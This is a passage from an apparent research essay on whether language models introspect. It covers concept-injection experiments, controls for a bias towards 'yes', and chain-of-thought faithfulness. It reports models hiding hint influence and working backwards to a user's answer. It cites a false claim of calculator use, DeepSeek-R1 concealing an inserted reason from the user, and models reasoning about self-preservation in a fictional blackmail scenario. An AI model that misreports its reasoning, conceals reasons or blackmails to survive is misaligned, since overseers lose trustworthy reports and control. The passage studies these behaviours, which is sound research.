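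A claim in the third row would still need a further check, because the answer slot might contain "bread" only as a topic and not as the word the model was about to say. The experimenter could copy the answer slot from a conversation in which the model had read about bread but been told to answer with a different word. If the model still claimed "bread", its verdict would depend on the topic. If it claimed the word only when the copied states had made that word likely, its verdict would depend on its earlier prediction.

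## A concept injected into earlier activations

An experimenter can ask a model whether someone has tampered with its activations, instead of whether it meant a word. In the first experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

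He made most of the vectors as in the prefill experiment, but made a few from pairs of contrasting prompts. To get a vector for capital letters, he recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. When he injected this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

Lindsey then ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, drawing the concepts from a list of 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. At the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. That is only about ten successes, and picking the best setting inflates the rate somewhat. But in 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed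 to detect one. A model that was guessing would have raised some false alarms, and it would seldom have named the right word.

Lindsey also counted an answer as a failure if the model wrote about the concept before claiming to notice a thought. A model that first writes about bread and then reports a thought about bread may have inferred the thought from its own tokens. In successful answers, the model claimed to notice something before it had written anything about the concept, so its own text could not have revealed the concept.

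The experiment still doesn't test access to earlier states. Lindsey started adding the vector at the line break before the question and kept adding it at every later position, including those where the model wrote its answer. The vector was therefore in the residual stream at the position where the model chose between claiming and denying a thought, so the model could have responded to its current activations without using the cache.

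### The playwright's bet

A model might also claim to detect an injection for a reason unrelated to noticing one. In *causal bypassing*, an intervention makes a report accurate without the report depending on the state it describes:

```
  intervention  ------>  altered state  ------>  accurate report
       |                                              ^
       |                                              |
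       +----------------------------------------------+
                         (bypass)
```

If researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, it may have noticed its own tendency, or the training may have taught it the description separately. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, credit the term for this problem to Morris and Plunkett, who thought the best available protection against it was the "yes" in Lindsey's experiment, the model's claim that it had received an injection. A vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection, so it seems unlikely to produce that claim directly. Naming bread is much weaker evidence, because the same vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway.

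Derek Shiller, whom Lindsey thanks for inspiring a further control, found a way a model could produce even the "yes" without detecting its own state. Suppose a playwright is offered $1,000 to work the word "aardvark" naturally into her play about Wilder Penfield, who stimulated patients' brains and asked what they felt. She has the patient answer yes and describe an aardvark. She hasn't seen an aardvark herself, and it doesn't matter to her what the patient would really have felt. She includes the "yes" only to introduce the word. Similarly, an injected vector could make a model tend to bring up bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to do so.

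Lindsey therefore changed the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no thought, so it could mention bread whichever answer it gave. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tried the same change on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, along with a prompt that promised a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. Both models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms. These results make the playwright explanation less likely, but they don't show what the models detected or whether they could detect it after the injection had stopped.

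### Injecting only while the model builds the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the injection of a concept from the model's answer. They injected nine concepts, including cats, bread, love, death and programming, into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. To get each concept's vector, they compared the model's activations on requests to talk about that concept with its activations on requests to talk about anything, and took the main direction in which the two differed.

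In the first exchange, a user message explained the experiment and the model's turn contained a fixed reply. While the model processed this exchange, the researchers added the vector in layers 21 to 42, which changed the keys and values above roughly the lowest third of the network. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability of "yes" after the supplied words "The answer is".

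The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the probability of "yes" is a controlled direct effect of the injection. Someone with only the transcript could not recover this effect even by rerunning the whole model, because the rebuilt cache would not contain the injection.

| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
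| Explanation of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Same, plus a document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 39.1 points |

These are averages over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The document contained Janus's argument about information flow and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The two rows are $\mathrm{CDE}(w)$ for two different texts $w$. A zero effect under one text proves little, since a researcher who had used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model had no access to the injection.

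To test whether the document worked because it was encouraging, or because its length gave the injection more positions to act on, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced it with texts of similar length: meaningless Latin, poetic prose about attention, cheerful advice on balcony gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. They measured accuracy as the average of the "yes" rate with an injection and the "no" rate without one, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was $(39.9+99.2)/2$, or about 70%, with the introspection document and no more than 57% with any of the others. For this model and question, the content of the document seems to have mattered.

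With the poetic text, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one. This is also a direct effect, but it makes the report less accurate, which shows that a report can depend on an earlier state through the cache and still be wrong about it.

The prompt's effect was also unpredictable in the two larger models in the study. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an accuracy of 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with any of the five, so the improvement did not depend on the explanation of how a cache works. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did well without a document, at 75.2%, but fell to 37.9% with the one on introspection. With that document, it reported an injection in 97% of trials without one and, by the accuracy formula, in only about 73% of trials with one. The injection still affected its answers, but made it less likely to report an injection.

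A "yes" also doesn't mean that the model knows what happened to it. In another version of the prompt, the researchers falsely said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the introspection document, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 84% on this question, higher than when the prompt truthfully described the injection. It apparently agreed to whichever intervention the prompt described whenever its cache contained an injected concept.

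Asking the model more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient at the moment produced accuracies of 68% to 84%, depending on the document. This question avoids the problem of false descriptions, but it is also less demanding. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the injected concept could lead the model to answer "yes" simply by being active.

The playwright explanation also applies to this experiment. The question included an instruction to describe the injected thought if the answer was yes, but no comparable instruction if the answer was no. A lasting tendency to mention the concept could therefore favour "yes". This can't be the whole explanation, because "yes" stayed at 0.3% when the same instruction was given without a document. But the document may have made "yes" a more natural line for an AI system in such a conversation. The experiment could easily add the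 alternative that Lindsey offered in his follow-up prompt.

### Control questions and the bias towards "yes"

If injection simply made "yes" more likely after any question, the result would have nothing to do with introspection. Lindsey asked his models 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injection did not make them say yes more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a wider range of controls:

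| Control questions | Example | Largest change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer clearly no | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 points |
| Answer clearly yes | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 points |
| Debatable | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing, correct answer no | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The tiny changes on the clear questions are weaker evidence than they seem. With the introspection document, injection raised "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies its odds by about 82. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.001% when asked whether people can breathe underwater, the same multiplication would raise it to only 0.08%, a change too small to distinguish from the observed ones. When the answer is already almost certainly yes, raising the odds further has no visible effect on the probability.

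The debatable questions are a better test, because the same multiplication would raise a probability of 50% to almost 99%. The probability of "yes" on these questions changed by at most 8 percentage points, so injection does not push every answer towards "yes" equally.

The changes on the confusing questions are harder to dismiss, although there were only four such questions and one, "Can you remember our previous conversations?", was itself about the model. With several of the documents, injection changed the answers to these questions more than the answer to the question about injection. With the introspection document, the 39.1-point rise exceeded any change on the controls, but part of that rise may come from injection making the model more willing to say yes when it is unsure.

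Any damage to the activations, meaningful or not, might also make a model uncertain. To check, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points and the concept vectors by 21.1. The random vectors had their largest effect, 10.9 points, under a prompt where the concept vectors had an effect of 45.1. Claude seems less selective when the disturbance is large. Lindsey found that much longer random vectors made Opus 4.1 report a thought in 9 of 100 trials.

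None of these controls closely resembles the injection question. A model might have no bias toward yes on a question about pizza and still tend to say yes whenever a researcher describes a strange experiment. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. They also wrote controls in the style of the injection question, which asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whether he had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

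For injections in many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports there are not evidence of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where the two rates differed. In layer 30, one of these, the strongest injection still made Qwen claim to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers and agree about the cow in 16%. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injected thoughts. The bias depends on the kind of story in the prompt, but in those layers it seems too small to explain all of the detection.

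### Knowing that and knowing what

A bias towards "yes" cannot help a model identify an injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list between runs, so a tendency to answer "truth" or "love" would not by itself produce the right digit. They took the digit probabilities from the state after layer 62, not from sampled answers, and left out the option "no injection".

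To summarise the answers, they calculated the *mutual information* between the injected concept $C$ and the predicted one $\hat C$, which is how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the truth:

$$I(C;\hat C)=H(\hat C)-H(\hat C\mid C)$$

With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum information about the concept is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts, which combined a poetic question with the history of human introspection, gave 1.66 bits. That leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts. The question about injected thoughts gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the introspection document. The transcript alone contains 0 bits about the concept because it is the same for all nine.

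The results were very uneven. Under the best prompt the model gave "programming" 99.9% of the probability when it was correct, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified cats or bread. The question about injected thoughts with the introspection document produced this pattern:

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average probability over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
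| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The high scores for "programming" and "truth" partly reflect how readily the model chose those words. "Love" is a clearer success despite its lower score, because the model gave the word eight times its average probability when "love" was the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less trouble in the similar test by Gurnee and colleagues, where it could usually name a word such as "lightning" after an injection confined to the user's turn.

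Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show that the injected content persists, not that the model recognises it. The cached states may contain "truth" just as they would after a passage about truth. When the list appears, the model could use attention to match the entries with those states and favour the best fit, as it could if asked for the topic of the conversation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and point out that the mutual information was highest under prompts where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

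The objection affects whether the answer counts as a report about the model's own state, but not the conclusion that the information came through cached activations. Whether the answer counts as such a report depends partly on whether introspection must be second-order, meaning that the model represents the state as its own.

A model can also detect an injection without identifying the concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, up to 53.9% of Qwen3-235B's coherent answers contained a claim to detect a thought, depending on the layer, but at most 13.9% named the right concept. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model produced a false positive, but there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection, too few to rule out occasional ones.

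"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things and had no evident connection to the injected concept. When Qwen is just asked to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. The models apparently detected that something was unusual but named a default word instead of the injected concept.

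The answers that mention apples also count against the playwright explanation. If a model claimed to detect a thought so that it could mention bread, we would expect it to mention bread, not apples.

Correct answers may have had a different source from wrong guesses. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the injected layer. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model names the right concept only after continued injection has pushed it away from its default.

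To test this, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the user's turn. Qwen still answered "yes" to detecting a thought almost as often as before, but for injections in layer 50 or above, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Because the researchers no longer added the vector at the positions where Qwen wrote its answer, its "yes" had to depend on altered cached states from earlier positions. This test is less strict than injecting the vector only into the first exchange, because the vector was still present while the model read the question.

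In a further test, they replaced "Ok.", the model's fixed reply to the explanation, with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to have detected a thought because of the odd reply alone. So the models could use text to work out what the thought was, but did not treat strange text in their own turn as evidence that a thought had been injected.

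Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and found detection rates from 0% for monuments to 97% for trees. A linear formula based on the concept vectors explained 44% of the variation. Detection is therefore not "content-agnostic" if that means every concept is equally easy to detect. A model may react more to some kinds of content than others even if it can't identify the concept.

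In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 24 prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that detection and identification rely on a shared capacity in this model. The correlations in the two larger models were 0.23 and 0.19 and not statistically significant, so the link may be specific to the 32-billion-parameter model.

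### Altered activations and odd inputs

Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a third kind of trial, with an odd prompt and unmodified activations. One such prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

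At first, the models could choose between only two answers, an injected thought or no manipulation. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. They detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms on normal trials, but they also classified many of the odd prompts as injections. This is a mild error, since they had no option for unusual text and "injection" was arguably the closer of the two answers.

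The second version ruled out that explanation by letting the models choose between manipulated text, manipulated activations and no manipulation. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it mostly answered that someone had altered its activations. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B seldom reported either manipulation and did not distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general, and that the results do not show that they monitor their own activations.

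Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that an odd prompt also changes a model's activations. A model that confuses an odd prompt with an injection may have access to its states but be unable to tell what caused them. This confusion would be unsurprising because researchers usually make the injected vectors from activations that text produces. If injecting "bread" puts the model in much the same state as reading about bread, that state may contain little evidence of where it came from.

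The three-way test does make a "yes" weaker evidence of an injection. The answers in the cache experiment depend on the altered activations, since the text was the same with and without the injection. But they do not show that the model could distinguish an injection from an unusual passage.

The prompts in the two studies also differ enough to matter. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiment. In the cache experiment, it did poorly without a document but well with any of the documents. Nobody appears to have combined the three answers with an injection that stops before the question.

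### A signal that fades near the output

When the 32-billion-parameter model denied an injection, some of its layers still contained evidence of one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the state after an intermediate layer $\ell$ as if it were the last:

$$p_t^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(U h_t^{\ell})$$

At the position where the model predicts "yes" or "no", injection began to raise the probability of "yes" at about layer 48. That probability approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept was injected peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell as well. Both larger models showed similar late drops.

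A reading of 100% doesn't mean the model would have said yes if it had stopped at that layer, because training fits the output matrix to the last layer only. Comparing runs with and without an injection is more informative. Lederman and Mahowald made a similar comparison in their two models, using only trials in which the model denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. On unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the rise.

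Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the late drop but do not test them. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in its training text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

Macar and colleagues provide evidence that training makes a model answer "no" by default. In Gemma 3 27B, they injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and looked for features that push the answer towards "no". The most important of these *gate features* are active in an ordinary run and weaken as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector points in one direction or its opposite. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called *evidence carriers*, each respond to some kinds of injection and help suppress the gate features. An injection therefore leads to "yes" largely by suppressing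 the default "no".

When the researchers reset the gates to their ordinary level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates had much less influence on naming the concept. When the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification use largely separate mechanisms.

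However, the circuit may not explain how a model detects an injection through the cache. Removing the attention of any one layer hardly affected detection, but replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. An MLP uses only the activations at its own position. Macar and colleagues appear to have kept injecting during the answer, as Lindsey did, in which case the vector was already present at the answering position. If the injection were confined to the first exchange, attention would have to bring the evidence to that position before any gate there could respond.

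Training after the initial language modelling seems to make these reports more discriminating. Base models, which have had only the initial training, claim to detect thoughts almost at random. The base version of Gemma did so in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without. OLMo 3.1 32B first detected some injections with almost no false alarms after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Further training on the preferred answers alone did not have this effect. The gates respond to injections much more weakly in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that the later training develops them.

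Models are reluctant to report injected concepts that they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to improve the reports and added it in every run. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without any false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive, because it does not fundamentally change which layers matter.

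Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that this makes learned reluctance a plausible reason the signal fades in Qwen's last layers, but they have not checked whether the same kinds of features cause the fading there.

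## Explaining an answer by rereading written reasoning

A model can report an injected concept only through cached activations, because the concept never appears in the transcript. Most questions about a model's earlier thinking don't have this limit, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When asked how it reached an answer, such a model can reread this *chain of thought* and describe the steps.

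Suppose a bus has 50 seats, and groups of 17 and 14 people get on. A user asks a model how many seats are free, and the model writes "17 + 14 = 31, and 50 − 31 = 19" and answers 19. If the user then asks how it got 19, the model can repeat both steps. The intermediate result 31 is now a token that enters the network at the first layer, so every layer can process it. Anyone else who reads the transcript can give the same explanation.

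The written reasoning also records which tokens were sampled, information that the activations computed before each sampling step do not contain. In this example, it shows that the model added the groups first instead of subtracting one of them from 50.

The text doesn't show how likely the alternative was or how certain the model was of 31. It may also omit something that influenced the answer. The model may even have settled on 19 before it wrote the first step. In that case, the steps only justify the answer, and repeating them would wrongly explain how the model reached it.

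### An answer without written steps

If the model answers immediately, the sampled tokens contain only the result of its calculation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It combined a rough estimate with the last digit, but its explanation afterward described carrying the 1.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the last digit to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. This feature responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers repeated the trace in the conversation that included the request for an explanation and found the same features.

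The report was partly right, since the model did use the last digits. But the model used its estimate of the overall size instead of carrying a 1, as the method taught at school does.

The states that produced "95" had left keys and values in the cache that the model could attend to while it explained itself. But its explanation described a standard method that any reader could have supplied from the sum and its answer, instead of reflecting those keys and values. So a model can have access to its earlier computation through the cache without using it in a self-report.

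The report may have failed because the model didn't consult the earlier states, or because those states were in a form it couldn't put into words. To find out, an experimenter could suppress the addition-table feature where the model chooses its answer, keep "95" in the transcript, and ask for the explanation again. If the explanation stayed the same for this and other features on the two paths, the report probably didn't depend on the calculation. If it changed, the model had used the earlier states but described them wrongly.

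Asking the model to write out its steps would only partly solve the problem. If it first wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", its later explanation would match the text. But it would still have computed the 15 internally, perhaps with the same addition-table feature. Written reasoning divides a calculation into smaller parts, but it doesn't show how the model computed each token.

### A number with a hidden origin

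Lindsey and colleagues also traced cases where a model's written steps matched its computation and cases where they didn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it wrote. It still got 8 for that step when the prompt suggested a different final answer.

The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for the model to compute directly. In one case, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, but the tracing method could have missed one.

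In another case, the user asked for five times this cosine and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine and then multiplied by 5. The trace showed it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the user's answer changed the written calculation to match.

If someone later asks where the 0.8 came from, the written steps make it look as if the model calculated the cosine. A suspicious reader might notice that 0.8 is exactly the value the user's answer requires. But direct evidence of the division exists only in the activations, so a report based on that evidence would have to draw on the cached activations.

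A model can also write down a reason that had little effect on what it did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where some responses amount to blackmail. The models' reasoning sometimes included statements about self-preservation, such as that their survival mattered more than ethical considerations. The researchers removed such a statement and let the model continue from that point, repeating this until the idea stopped reappearing. They then compared how often the model chose blackmail with and without the idea in its reasoning.

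Removing the statements about self-preservation made almost no difference, while removing sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. If a model reread its reasoning and explained that it had wanted to survive, it would quote itself correctly but probably be wrong about the cause.

### Tests with edits and hints

In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

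If an answer stays the same after an edit to the reasoning, it may still depend on that reasoning, because the model may ignore an inserted sentence that doesn't fit. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other reasoning had little effect on the final decision. Sentences similar in meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the harmful response.

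More recent tests change the question instead of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends a study in which Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and metadata that pointed to an answer. When adding a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

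Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which a model acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found a similar spread on graduate-level science questions, with 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

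These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. The rates also vary with the type of hint. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases but "consistency" hints in only 35.5%.

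*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention the hint. A hint might lead the model to recall one fact instead of another, and the answer might then depend on the written argument from that fact. The model's later explanation would correctly describe the argument but not why the model chose it.

Such omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' reasoning on matched pairs of prompts. Models applied different standards depending on which of two locations a question listed first, but never mentioned the order.

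### From written reasoning to a later explanation

The hint tests examine what a model writes before it answers. The model's later explanation of its answer can be wrong even if the relevant reason is in that text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting a reason into the model's reasoning.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, they chose an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. They inserted a sentence telling the model to leave that item out and giving a reason, then let the model continue its reasoning. The reason was either plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing. They counted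 an explanation as disclosure if the model repeated the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
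| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an inserted reason, over 99% of lists contained the item, so the inserted text clearly changed the answers. But the models usually gave some other explanation, except for Qwen3-235B when the inserted reason was plausible.

The rates probably understate disclosure somewhat. One passage in the paper implies that the researchers asked the question after every insertion, even when the item was still in the list. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed a plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where it had left the item out. The scoring also excluded any answer in which a model mentioned the sentence but denied writing it, although the denial would have been correct.

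Still, in at least one conversation the model clearly had access to the inserted reason. Before answering the follow-up question, DeepSeek-R1 recalled it in its new reasoning and added, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then told the user that it had concentrated on later scientists. The system prompt in this conversation told the model that its reasoning was private. If the main experiment used the same prompt, the low rates partly reflect how the models understood that instruction.

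Young found a comparable gap between reasoning and visible answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He interprets this gap as suppression. But a keyword search can count a mention of the hint as an acknowledgement even if the model doesn't say the hint influenced its answer, and a short answer leaves out much of the reasoning.

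### States beneath the reread words

When a model rereads its reasoning, it attends to keys and values instead of reading the words off a page. In the first layer, these depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on everything that came before. With $P$ for the prompt and $c_1,\dots,c_i$ for the reasoning up to position $i$, and leaving out position information, the keys are

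$$k_i^{1}=k^{1}(c_i),\qquad k_i^{\ell}=k^{\ell}(P,c_1,\dots,c_i)\quad\text{for }\ell\ge 2$$

and the values have the same form. In a 64-layer model, 63 layers therefore offer more than the bare word. The entry at "31" in the coach example may include that this is the number of passengers, and perhaps also how certain the model was about it. Rereading therefore always mixes the token route with the cached route.

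The mixture matters when the prompt contains something that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose a model writes the same argument for option B whether or not the prompt says that a professor favours B. The keys and values computed for the argument's tokens can still differ between the two cases. A later explanation could therefore mention the professor only when the prompt did, even if the model could no longer attend to the prompt.

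Jia and colleagues use a measure that blocks attention to the prompt in this way. They compare the model's normal probabilities for the answer $A$ with those it gives when the answer positions can attend to the reasoning $C$ but not to the prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big)$$

This value is zero if blocking the prompt changes nothing. They treat a small value as a sign that the information reached the answer through the reasoning. But the reasoning positions can still attend to the prompt, so their keys and values may carry a hint that is missing from the written reasoning. A small value therefore doesn't prove that the relevant information was in the text.

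In one of their tests, an outside model receives the reasoning, and they measure how uncertain it is about the answer. This test is stricter in this respect because none of the first model's keys and values carry over. The outside model was less uncertain when the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged hints more often. But they compared only two models, and another measure, based on blocking attention to the reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order.

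### Separating the words from the states

Giving written reasoning to another model keeps the words but removes the original activations. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, did this with five models, after a separate model had removed any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, the models agreed on the answer in 25% of comparisons at baseline and in 66% when given the same reasoning. The words alone therefore determined much of the result. Better problem solving doesn't fully explain the increase, because the models also converged on wrong answers.

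Written reasoning contains some information specific to the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model tried to predict models' answers with and without written reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved exact predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but improved those of other models' answers by only 18.2 on average. Since the judge saw only text, an outside reader could use even the information specific to Llama.

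Both experiments concern the answer, not a later explanation of it. To test a self-report, an experimenter could ask the original model and a second model to explain the same transcript, then use interventions to check which explanation was closer to the answer's actual cause. If the original model's explanation was no closer, the comparison would provide no evidence that the model had used anything beyond the text.

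Paraphrasing separates the routes less well, because the model computes new keys and values for the paraphrase while attending to the original prompt, so a hint in the prompt can still influence those keys and values. Since paraphrasing changes the words but keeps their meaning, it can show whether a model has encoded something in its exact phrasing. Lanham and colleagues found no sign that models' better performance with written reasoning came from such encoding.

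Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where this hint was effective, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then placed its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the response 100 times from each point.

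The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. Because the model recomputed all the keys and values without the hint, this influence must have come through the words. Part of the effect is expected, since the researchers had selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer. But they also found that the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. The hint apparently made the model less likely to question itself. Neither a human reader nor the model could discover this from a single piece of reasoning.

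To isolate the cached route, an experimenter has to keep the text fixed and change the cached activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* did this for a prefilled one-word answer, and some Claude models then changed what they said about whether they had meant the word. A version for written reasoning could use a prompt with a hint and a neutral prompt of equal length, each followed by the same reasoning. The experimenter would save both caches and combine the entries for the neutral prompt with the entries for the reasoning from the hinted run. They would then ask the model whether anything had inclined it towards its answer before it worked through the problem.

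With the combined cache, the model could not attend to the hint or to any words that mention it. If it still reported an inclination more often than with the fully neutral cache, the difference would be a controlled direct effect of the states cached for the reasoning tokens. These states would also be more natural than injected ones, because the model would have computed them from ordinary text.

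## Models that feed back vectors instead of words

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's output reaches later steps only as a sampled token. That output is a vector as wide as a token embedding, so software can instead feed it directly into the first layer at the next step. Several research models do this, which leaves no text of their reasoning to reread.

### One step of Coconut

The best-known example is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model reads a question in the usual way until a special marker switches it to latent mode. At the marker's position it runs all its layers, but nothing samples a token from the result. The final state, after normalisation, becomes the input at the next position:

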